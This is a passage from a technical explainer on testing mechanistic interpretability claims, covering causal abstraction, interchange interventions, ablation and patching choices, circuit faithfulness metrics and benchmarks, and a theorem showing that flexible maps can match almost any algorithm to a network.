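The "and" network needs only one direction for its first input, the row (0.94, 0.34). Its activations are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base (false, true) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source (true, true). The difference, (0.94, 0.34), lies entirely along the chosen direction, so the formula adds all of it to the base activations and gives (0.60, 1.28). Their sum, 1.88, is above the threshold, so the network returns "true", whereas copying only the first neuron had failed.

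### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the network they had trained on hierarchical equality. They could not match B1 and B2 to separate sets of neurons, but after a rotation, IIA reached 100%. Nobody had designed this network to contain the two variables, and inspecting its weights gives no hint of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues have since replicated the result.

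They also fine-tuned a pretrained language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. The answer depends on how the two words are related. For example, a statement about a dog may entail the same statement about a mammal. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first word entails the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%.

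But the two perfect scores had different explanations. In the language model, the activations that seemed to represent entailment consisted of separate representations of the two words. Copying the representations of "dog" and "mammal" into another sentence pair also copies the relation between them, so the test succeeds whether or not the network has already computed that relation. In the hierarchical equality network, the representation of B1 did not break down into representations of the two objects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that this network computes the relation as a separate step.

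An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% means that the copied activations are sufficient to control the answer as the algorithm requires, but not that they contain only the proposed variable. To show that, a researcher has to test whether the same activations also match the values from which the variable is computed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also searches for a high IIA and then reports it, so it can find a spurious match even when it is limited to rotations.

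### How to read a partial match

Large networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need to measure how close they come. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by adding three researcher choices to the basic condition: a measure of similarity between the two sides of the equation, a probability for each intervention, and a way of summarising the similarities in one number. IIA is the version that scores each test as 1 if the final answers agree and 0 if they don't, and averages the scores. Someone concerned with safety might prefer to report the worst disagreement, since an average can hide a rare but serious failure.

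An IIA of 0.9 means that the network gave the algorithm's answer in 90% of the tests. How impressive this is depends on how often the intervention should have changed the answer. If the objects for hierarchical equality are drawn at random from ten shapes, the first pair matches in only 10% of questions, so base and source have different values of B1 in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of tests. In the other 82%, the answer should stay the same. The log in the table program from the first section would therefore score 0.82, because it plays no part in producing the answer and intervening on it never changes anything.

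A network that scored 0.9 on the same tests might be right every time the answer should stay the same, but in only 44% of the cases where it should change (0.08 out of 0.18). If the researcher instead chose pairs so that half the interventions should change the answer, the log would score 0.5. A network's score of 0.9 could then mean that it was right in 80% of the cases where the answer should change. Reporting these cases separately would remove the ambiguity and take almost no extra work.

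The failures may also be concentrated on a few inputs or spread across all of them. If a network follows the algorithm on 95% of inputs, and a test succeeds only when both of its inputs are among that 95%, the network's IIA would be about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. Another network could get the same score with failures scattered over every input. The algorithm would be a good account of the first network but might be wrong about the second.

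A score of 70% alone can't show whether the analysis is mostly right or the algorithm is a completely misleading account of the network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

An algorithm that fits a network less closely can sometimes explain it better. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with this exception written into it would fit perfectly. The usual algorithm fits slightly less well, but it lets a researcher say that the network misrepresents that pair and gets the answer wrong as a result. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may also be more useful for prediction. Preferring it seems reasonable for one odd input, but harder to defend when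 the exceptions make up a tenth of the tests.

### Using different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues propose combining several algorithms when one fits only some inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible problems. The model solved the task perfectly. They then used DAS to look for various intermediate values at each of the model's 12 layers.

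Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately, which suggests the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot use Z while processing Y. But none of the partial sums fitted perfectly, and the change from separate numbers to a total was gradual, with no clean break between steps at any layer.

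The total X + Y + Z matched perfectly at every layer, including those where the model apparently had not begun to add. As in the sentence task, the copied activations, spread over 256 coordinates, carried everything the model needed to produce the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call the account based on this total trivial, because it amounts to restating that the model gets from the numbers to their sum.

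A combined model divides the inputs into regions and uses a different algorithm in each. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial algorithm, which goes straight to the total, when X is larger. Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of such a model by the share of inputs it assigns to nontrivial algorithms. Using the trivial algorithm for every input guarantees a perfect IIA but explains nothing. Applying one detailed algorithm to every input gives the strongest model but risks more failures.

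To find the regions, they first test every pair of inputs twice, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. They then set a minimum IIA and, for each candidate algorithm, collect the inputs with the best results until adding another would take the average below that minimum. They assign the largest collection to its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. Any inputs that no candidate can explain go to the trivial account.

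Combining algorithms helped most when the required IIA was high, both for addition at layer 7 and for a second task, in which GPT-2 small determined whether short logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)" were true. The second task has only 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 1 at layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than about half of those inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

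With the requirement lowered to 0.8, every account of the logic task, single or combined, covered all the inputs. A researcher who accepted 0.8 would have had no basis for choosing between them. Because the task has only two possible answers, some of that agreement is bound to occur by chance.

The method makes a partial match more informative by showing where an algorithm fits as well as how often. However, its regions are lists of inputs that happened to pass the tests together. For an open-ended capability, a researcher would need a rule that assigns new inputs to regions, such as "X is at most 3", and would need to check it on inputs that weren't used to find it.

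## What do the other common tests of a mechanistic claim measure?

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm, but many mechanistic accounts don't specify an algorithm. A researcher may claim only that certain attention heads carry out a behaviour, or that one head passes information to another. Researchers usually test such a claim by replacing some of the network's activations and seeing how the output changes. The meaning of a good result depends on which activations they replace and with what.

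### What an ablation removes

In a hypothetical model, one component outputs 9 when the first name in a sentence is the repeated one, and 11 when the second name is. A later component subtracts 10 and passes on the result, which is normally −1 or 1. There are three common ways to ablate the earlier component.

Zero ablation sets the earlier component's output to 0, so the later component passes on −10, a value it never produces in ordinary use. Mean ablation sets the output to the average, 10, so the later component passes on 0, which carries no information about the names. Resampling ablation uses the output from another prompt, so the later component passes on a realistic −1 or 1, but that value may indicate the wrong name.

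If zero ablation makes the network's answers worse, the component contributed something, but the test doesn't show what. A component that always output 10 would carry no information about names, yet setting it to 0 would still make the answers worse, because the later component relies on that constant. Someone could wrongly conclude that it identifies the repeated name. Mean and resampling ablation avoid this mistake, since they replace 10 with 10. But they can lead someone to conclude that a component does nothing when it supplies something the network needs on every prompt.

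Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead to study indirect object identification (IOI). They averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name was repeated, because every such sentence repeats a name.

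### Following information through the network

Activation patching is an interchange intervention, usually between two versions of a prompt that differ in a crucial detail. The researcher measures how much the output changes, without comparing the output with an algorithm's prediction. A large effect means that the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. A head that only passes on a result from earlier heads would show the same effect as one that computes the result itself.

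The direction of the copying also affects the result. A researcher can put altered activations into the original run and see whether performance falls, or put original activations into the altered run and see whether it recovers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that restoring a circuit's activations in the altered run lets the restored information flow onwards through components outside the circuit. The circuit may therefore pass the test even if it depends on components that the explanation leaves out.

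Path patching is more specific than changing a head's output everywhere, which normally affects all downstream components. It changes only what chosen later components receive directly from the head. Wang and colleagues first patched the direct route from each head to GPT-2 small's output. Patching three heads sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and patching two others increased it. They then patched the routes into the part of those three heads that determines where they attend, and found the heads that make them attend less to "John".

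These experiments located the important heads but did not show what they did. To find out, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's fixed weights. For each of the three heads, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three Name Mover Heads. Path patching would have given much the same result if the heads had promoted the correct name in some other way.

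### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is the most widely used of the IOI study's three criteria for a circuit. In general, it means how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Circuit researchers usually measure a narrower property, which is whether the output stays close to the full model's when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

For IOI, the score uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, and the circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87%. A high score means that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task under that ablation, but it does not rule out useless components, since the entire network scores 100%.

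A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, a researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the full model then performs better than the circuit, the circuit is missing something. A minimal circuit contains nothing irrelevant, so removing any component should make a difference, though perhaps only after certain others have been removed. Both criteria involve searching through sets of components, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. In practice, a pass means that nobody found a counterexample among the sets they tried.

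A circuit can also meet all three criteria while the description of what each head does is wrong, because the criteria test only which components belong in the circuit. They also don't test anything the researcher leaves switched on. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the blocks that transform information at each position when they tested their circuit of attention heads. In a separate experiment, they removed all of these blocks after the first layer, and GPT-2 small could no longer do the task.

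### Self-repair

Researchers can test whether a component is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour disappears. But other components may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In the first known example, from IOI, Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, and other heads that normally contribute little began copying the correct name instead. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads.

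*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined this compensation in more detail. Two heads that normally make the correct name less likely accounted for 39% of it. They suppress names that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress less when the Name Mover Heads are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. The model compensated imperfectly for the loss of many individual heads in later layers, and models of other sizes and families showed the same self-repair.

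Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference. If removing it causes other heads to add 2 more, the total falls by only 1, and the head looks a third as important as it is. If the others made up the full 3, a necessity test would show no effect, even though the head adds 3 on every ordinary prompt. Removing these backup heads as well would expose the mistake, but the researcher has to know which heads they are.

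Self-repair can also make tests of sufficiency misleading. A proposed circuit might include the backups but leave out the Name Mover Heads. Testing it means ablating everything outside it, including the Name Mover Heads, and that ablation activates the backups. The circuit could then score well even though the model doesn't normally produce the answer that way.

### How much the score depends on the method

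Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of internal mechanisms and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the IOI circuit. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. Limiting ablation to the word positions that the circuit specifies best matches the original hypothesis, but it gave a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the correct name by a larger margin than the full model does. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every position in the sentence gave lower scores than ablating only the specified ones. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

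A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose that on two prompts the full model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives both a mean of 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores.

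The average also hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others can look faithful on average, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

They don't think one ablation is right for every purpose. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they take that step for granted and ask only how the model picks the name. The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Later work has begun to report this dependence directly. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) fixed its sets of heads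 and measured their effects under removal and under patching in both directions.

### Comparing circuits with ideals and with chance

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what an ideal circuit, or a random one, would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made both comparisons for six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models, for the tasks IOI, Greater-Than (giving a plausible end year for an event), induction (repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of a word) and Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation).

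They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other about equally often, with a tolerance of 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers have just added at random.

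The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, Docstring passed only minimality, and IOI and Greater-Than failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of Greater-Than's with little loss of faithfulness.

A circuit can pass the equivalence test while differing greatly from the model on every input, if it errs in each direction equally often. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference, so some circuits may have passed because the test was weak.

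The comparison with random circuits was more favourable. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But when Shi and colleagues knocked out components by substituting activations from altered prompts, removing the entire model surprisingly did less damage than removing the circuit on both tasks. This did not happen under zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

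Later studies have made random comparisons routine. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 outperformed the random sets. A test that every candidate passes so easily can rule out nonsense but can't help researchers choose between serious candidates. *MechRL* (2026) also checks whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit contains the components people had already identified. The second check is only as good as the earlier analysis, and Shi and colleagues had found unnecessary connections in two of the standard circuits.

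The best of many candidate sets will look good partly by luck. To account for this, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats the whole search under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable. A result that is unusual under this null hypothesis is unlikely to come from selection alone, but according to the paper, it still doesn't establish that the chosen set is minimal or unique.

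### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed hypothesis. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022. The researcher writes down a small computation and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. The method then resamples every activation that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. It also replaces the activations that should matter, but only with ones from inputs that give the corresponding variable the same value.

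In hierarchical equality, for example, B1 is "same" for both (A, A, B, B) and (C, C, D, E). If the hypothesis about B1 is right, copying its activations from the second question into the first should leave the answer at "yes". Interchange interventions can also copy activations from questions where B1 has a different value.

Causal scrubbing also treats the paths through the network separately. If one activation feeds two later components, each component can receive a replacement activation computed on a different input. This can expose errors that ordinary interventions miss, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such experiments out of their study and describe the approach as often intractable in practice.

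A hypothesis passes causal scrubbing if the replacements roughly preserve the network's average performance. Because the test compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. The test also has trouble with hypotheses that treat irrelevant details as important, as the following example shows.

A network solves hierarchical equality with two activations, u and v. Activation u records whether the first pair of objects matches, and v records whether the second pair does. Under a false account, u and v each store all four objects, and the final step compares the first pair as stored in v with the second pair as stored in u. Causal scrubbing can replace an activation only with its value on a question for which, under the account, it would store the same contents. Because those contents are the whole question, u and v can be replaced only with their values on the same question. The replacements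 therefore never change the activations, and the false account passes the test perfectly.

An interchange intervention refutes this account. If we copy u from the run on C, D, E, E into the run on A, A, B, B, the network has "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second, so it answers "no". The account predicts "yes", because according to the account v still holds the first pair, A, A, and u now holds the second, E, E.

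The account also fails a third kind of test, locally consistent abstraction. The researcher learns functions that read the algorithm's variables from the network's activations, then checks separately for each step that the input values determine the output value according to the algorithm. No function can recover four objects from u, which records only whether two of them match.

But checking each step separately can also miss errors. For example, a network might compute a number twice, in two identical parts, and output the average. An account that mentions only one part can pass the local test, because the two parts always agree in ordinary runs. Suppose both parts hold 6, and an experimenter changes the one in the account to 2 by copying from another input. The output becomes 4, but the account predicts 2, so the account fails the interchange test.

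A network that always answers "no" produces the reverse disagreement. Someone claims that it first works out whether a number is prime and then ignores the result. If that were true, intervening on the supposed primality variable would never change the output. It never does, so the claim passes both causal scrubbing and a test of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The claim would fail a test of locally consistent abstraction if nothing in the activations encodes primality.

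So none of the three methods is simply stricter than the others, and the choice between them depends partly on which mistake a researcher most needs to avoid. An auditor who has to disable a dangerous mechanism would want a test that detects a second copy of it. Someone writing a scientific explanation may worry more about describing a computation that never takes place.

### Networks with a known mechanism

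Another way to judge a test is to try it on a network whose mechanism is already known. Tracr is software that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. For each position in a text, one Tracr network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

Even here the right answer depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a connection in this network that carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection seems essential. Resampling replaces it with identical information from another prompt, so the connection seems irrelevant. An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods had used an answer key suited to zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate individual connections, as the third already did. With an answer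 key suited to resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The result was the same for a second Tracr network, which reverses its input.

Compiled networks look quite different from trained ones, and *InterpBench* (2024) is meant to narrow the gap. It contains 85 transformers trained to follow Tracr programs, using interventions to match attention heads and other components to the program's variables. Another model has a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

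*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines a planted circuit with tests on ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One track scores methods that find circuits, and the other scores methods that find the variables of a proposed algorithm in a model's activations.

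The circuit track defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, so that nobody can gain an advantage by choosing a convenient one. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f across sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. If f were 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, but CMD would be 0.5 and reveal the mismatch.

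On the planted IOI circuit, MIB can instead check whether a method finds the right connections. It uses AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. The table compares exact patching, which tests every connection separately, with two much faster methods that estimate the effects of patching from gradients.

| Method | IOI in GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | IOI in Qwen-2.5 (CMD, lower is better) | Planted IOI circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
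|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Simple gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Multi-step gradient estimate using activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exact patching had the best score of the four on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Nobody knows the correct circuit for GPT-2 small, so exact patching's CMD of 0.02 there shows that its circuits reproduce the model's preference but can't show that they contain the right connections.

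*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest full round of MIB results that allows a direct comparison. The task, held in late 2025, covered eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. The best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small remained 0.02, which leaves little room for improvement on that task. The best CPR rose from 2.30 to 2.43, so the winning circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the model they came from. No method was clearly best overall. One achieved a CMD of 0.03 on the easier science questions in Gemma-2 but 0.45 on the simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where an older method had scored 0.09.

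The variable track uses IIA for most tasks. In the original results, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall, while sparse autoencoders, which learn candidate features without seeing the proposed algorithm, did no better than ordinary neurons. In the shared task, one team modified DAS and raised average accuracy in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Finding the carry in two-digit addition was harder, and both methods reached only 65% at the best layer. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls on the flexible, non-linear maps in the competition, because these maps might learn a variable that the model doesn't use.

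These scores cover only part of a model's behaviour. The variable track excludes every example the model gets wrong, so a good score doesn't show that an account explains the model's errors. The circuit track treats attention heads and the blocks between them as whole units, which are coarser than the individual neurons studied in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The range of tasks is also narrow. *CircuitKIT* (2026) attributes this largely to the difficulty of constructing suitable pairs of prompts, and offers templates for building them from other datasets.

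### From planted mechanisms to trained ones

Success on a planted mechanism may not carry over to a model that nobody designed. The builders choose which components carry which variables, so the mechanism fits the units that circuit methods search. Compiled networks can also have idle components. In the Tracr network that counts "x", one attention layer and one later block do nothing. In GPT-2 small, components outside the main route may start to affect the output once an experimenter intervenes, because of self-repair. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the compiled circuits passed every strict test and none of the four circuits from trained models passed them all.

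Yet some problems affect both kinds of network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. They made the circuits by swapping parts of known circuits for other components, and judged each by how often it gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, for Greater-Than, a valid year. With resampling, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four tasks in trained language models, and in 0.7% to 16.3% across ten InterpBench tasks.

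The error rate could be much higher with a different ablation. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 53.4% of pairs, which is close to chance. In those pairs, it gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the better circuit, on average. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods and scored with resampling, the error rate was between 13.2% and 24.4%, depending on the method.

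Geng and colleagues argue that ablating the rest of the network changes a circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well partly because it happens to work with the replacements. When they restored certain signals from the intact model, they reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they had selected. Their own standard isn't free of this problem, because they also used resampling to measure performance on new prompts. Some disagreement is also natural, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. That could explain many of the near ties, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

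## Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

Philosophers of mind faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did, when they asked what makes a brain or other physical object run a particular computation. An early answer was that the object's states must map onto the computation's states, so that whenever the computation moves from one state to the next, the object moves between the corresponding states. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is too weak, because almost any object implements almost any computation under a loose enough mapping.

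Even a rock can be matched to a program. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C in four seconds, while a rock in the sun gets slightly warmer each second. If we label the rock's first and third temperatures "A", its second "B" and its fourth "C", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) and in later papers. He divided a computation's state into components and required the object to have a separate part for each. The parts must also depend on one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. If the program would have gone from A to C on a different input, the rock must have been disposed to do the same. The temperature labels fail this test because they cover only the one sequence that happened.

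Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own coordinates in the network, and researchers use interventions to check what would have happened if a variable had taken another value. Geiger, Harding and Icard present causal abstraction as a precise version of the idea that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure. But Sutter and colleagues proved that even these requirements rule out almost nothing if researchers may use any invertible map.

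### Recoding a circuit

The alternative circuit for hierarchical equality from the first section shows how a map can produce a match. In that circuit, D1 records whether the two items in the first pair are the same, and D2 holds the final answer. Here 1 stands for "same" and "yes", and 0 stands for "different" and "no".

The function XNOR returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. To turn the circuit's variables into those of the usual algorithm, set B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2):

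| D1 | D2 (answer) | B1 | B2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recoding loses no information, since D2 = XNOR(B1, B2) recovers the original values. For an input of two circles and two stars, all four variables are 1. If we override B1 with 0 and leave B2 at 1, translating back gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. The intervention on B1 has therefore changed both of the circuit's variables, and the circuit outputs "no", as the algorithm does.

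Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the representation of B1 here has to be understood through an operation on the circuit, not simply as a set of the circuit's states. Still, the recoding is one short formula that works for any four objects, while the maps in the theorem can be much less regular.

### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues study causal abstraction as researchers usually test it, with an invertible map at each layer and values copied from runs on other inputs. They prove that every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

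- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

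The second condition requires each layer to keep different inputs apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets this condition, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third condition can fail in language models because some tokens may never be the top prediction, though earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

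None of the conditions concerns how the network gets from its input to its answer, so a network that follows the algorithm and one that does something completely different can both satisfy them.

### How the proof works, on four inputs

The proof uses the fact that a single real number can identify any item on an endless list. The map can therefore make every coordinate encode the whole activation, and so the input that produced it. Each coordinate then contains enough information to work out the value that its variable in the algorithm should have.

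Copying a coordinate from one run into another then creates a mixture of two codes that no input produces on its own. The map still has to translate this mixture back into activations, but ordinary runs don't determine which ones. The proof can therefore use activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough of these, because a tiny change to the activations usually doesn't change the answer, so each answer has a continuous region of activations.

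A network with two switches as input, each 0 or 1, illustrates the construction. Its first hidden neuron copies the first switch, and its second copies the second. The network outputs "yes" if the first neuron is above 0.5. The second neuron has no effect on the output, so it is "yes" only when the first switch is 1.

The algorithm finds the position of the first switch indirectly. It computes a variable V, which records whether the two switches match, and then answers "yes" if V is "match" and the second switch is 1, or if V is "mismatch" and the second switch is 0. The answer is "yes" exactly when the first switch is 1, so the algorithm and the network agree on all four inputs. The table shows the algorithm's answer for each combination of base and source, with V taken from the source.

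| Base | V from 00 | V from 01 | V from 10 | V from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **01** | yes | no | no | yes |
| **10** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **11** | yes | no | no | yes |

We number the inputs 1 to 4 and give the activations for input n the new coordinates (n, n), where the first coordinate stands for V. Copying the first coordinate from source s into base b gives (s, b). If s and b are the same, this is an ordinary activation. The other 12 pairs are mixtures, and we can choose which neuron activations each one translates back to. We set the first neuron to 1 if the table requires "yes" and to 0 if it requires "no". We set the second neuron to 10s + b, which keeps the 12 results distinct from one another and from the four ordinary activations.

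Suppose the base is 00 and the source is 01. The mixture is (2, 1), the table requires "yes", and the map sends the mixture to the activations (1, 21). The first neuron is above 0.5, so the network answers "yes". All 16 interventions succeed in the same way, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, although this network never compares its switches.

We could match the same network to a different algorithm by changing only the off-diagonal entries of the table. We filled in the table by running the algorithm by hand, and the map then forced the network to give those answers. The map also depends on activations that never occur in use, such as 21 for a neuron that is normally 0 or 1. Each copied coordinate came from a real run, but no real run produced the combination. The table also has no entry for a fifth input. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form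 of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn one from limited data.

### What maps can learn in practice

To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original experiments on hierarchical equality with three kinds of map. For the first, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best group of them. The second was linear, as in ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS). The third was a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network built so that every step can be undone exactly. A RevNet can represent complicated non-linear maps, and making its layers wider or adding more of them lets it represent more complicated ones.

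With linear maps, the match to the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially at the third layer of the trained network, as in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet, which is much deeper than the three-layer network it was used to describe, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. From the linear maps, one would conclude that the comparisons are easiest to find early in the network, but the RevNet results give no reason to prefer one layer to another.

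They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of more than 80% on hierarchical equality. In these tests each pair of objects matched half the time, so an intervention with no effect should score about 50%. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to implement one of two known algorithms in their second layer. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks the middle pair and, separately, whether either outer pair matches. The other checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match. Linear maps matched the planted algorithm perfectly but scored only about 0.75 or 0.65 on the other, depending on which was planted.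 With RevNets, the difference almost or completely disappeared. This is the clearest evidence against flexible maps, because the planted algorithm was known and the RevNets could not identify it.

For indirect object identification (IOI), Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, recording which of the two names appears again later in the sentence. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect in models with random weights and somewhat worse in the two small models after training. The researchers suggest that training had compressed the small models' activations into fewer directions, which made the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

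The theorem assumes that the network already succeeds at the task, so it does not cover random models or models that fail. The two-switch example helps to explain why such models can still match the algorithm. Copying from a different sentence creates a mixture, and a flexible map can send that mixture to activations that produce the correct name, whatever the model would output on its own. The test is guaranteed to reveal the model's own failures only when the base and the source are the same sentence.

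The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, including before the first step. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So the network did change as it learned the task, even though the eight-layer RevNet gave the same score before and after.

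### Hard to learn, or easy?

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe these experiments differently, writing that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions that the theorem guarantees, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is hard to reconcile with perfect scores on random language models, unless the two results come from different experiments.

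One experiment that fits their description well used the algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. The algorithm's IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, including RevNets. A RevNet trained on 1,280,000 examples did not get above 55% even on those examples, but with only 1,000 training examples it got more than 99% of them right. This suggests that it could memorise a short list but lacked the capacity for the full map.

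Sutter and colleagues measured distances between activations to see why. The trained network keeps different objects apart, but only slightly. In the first layer, the closest two inputs that agree on both comparisons were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest two that disagree on at least one were 0.011 apart, nearly 20 times as far. In the raw input, the same ratio is about two. The activations still contain the first object's identity, but a map has to magnify very small differences to use it.

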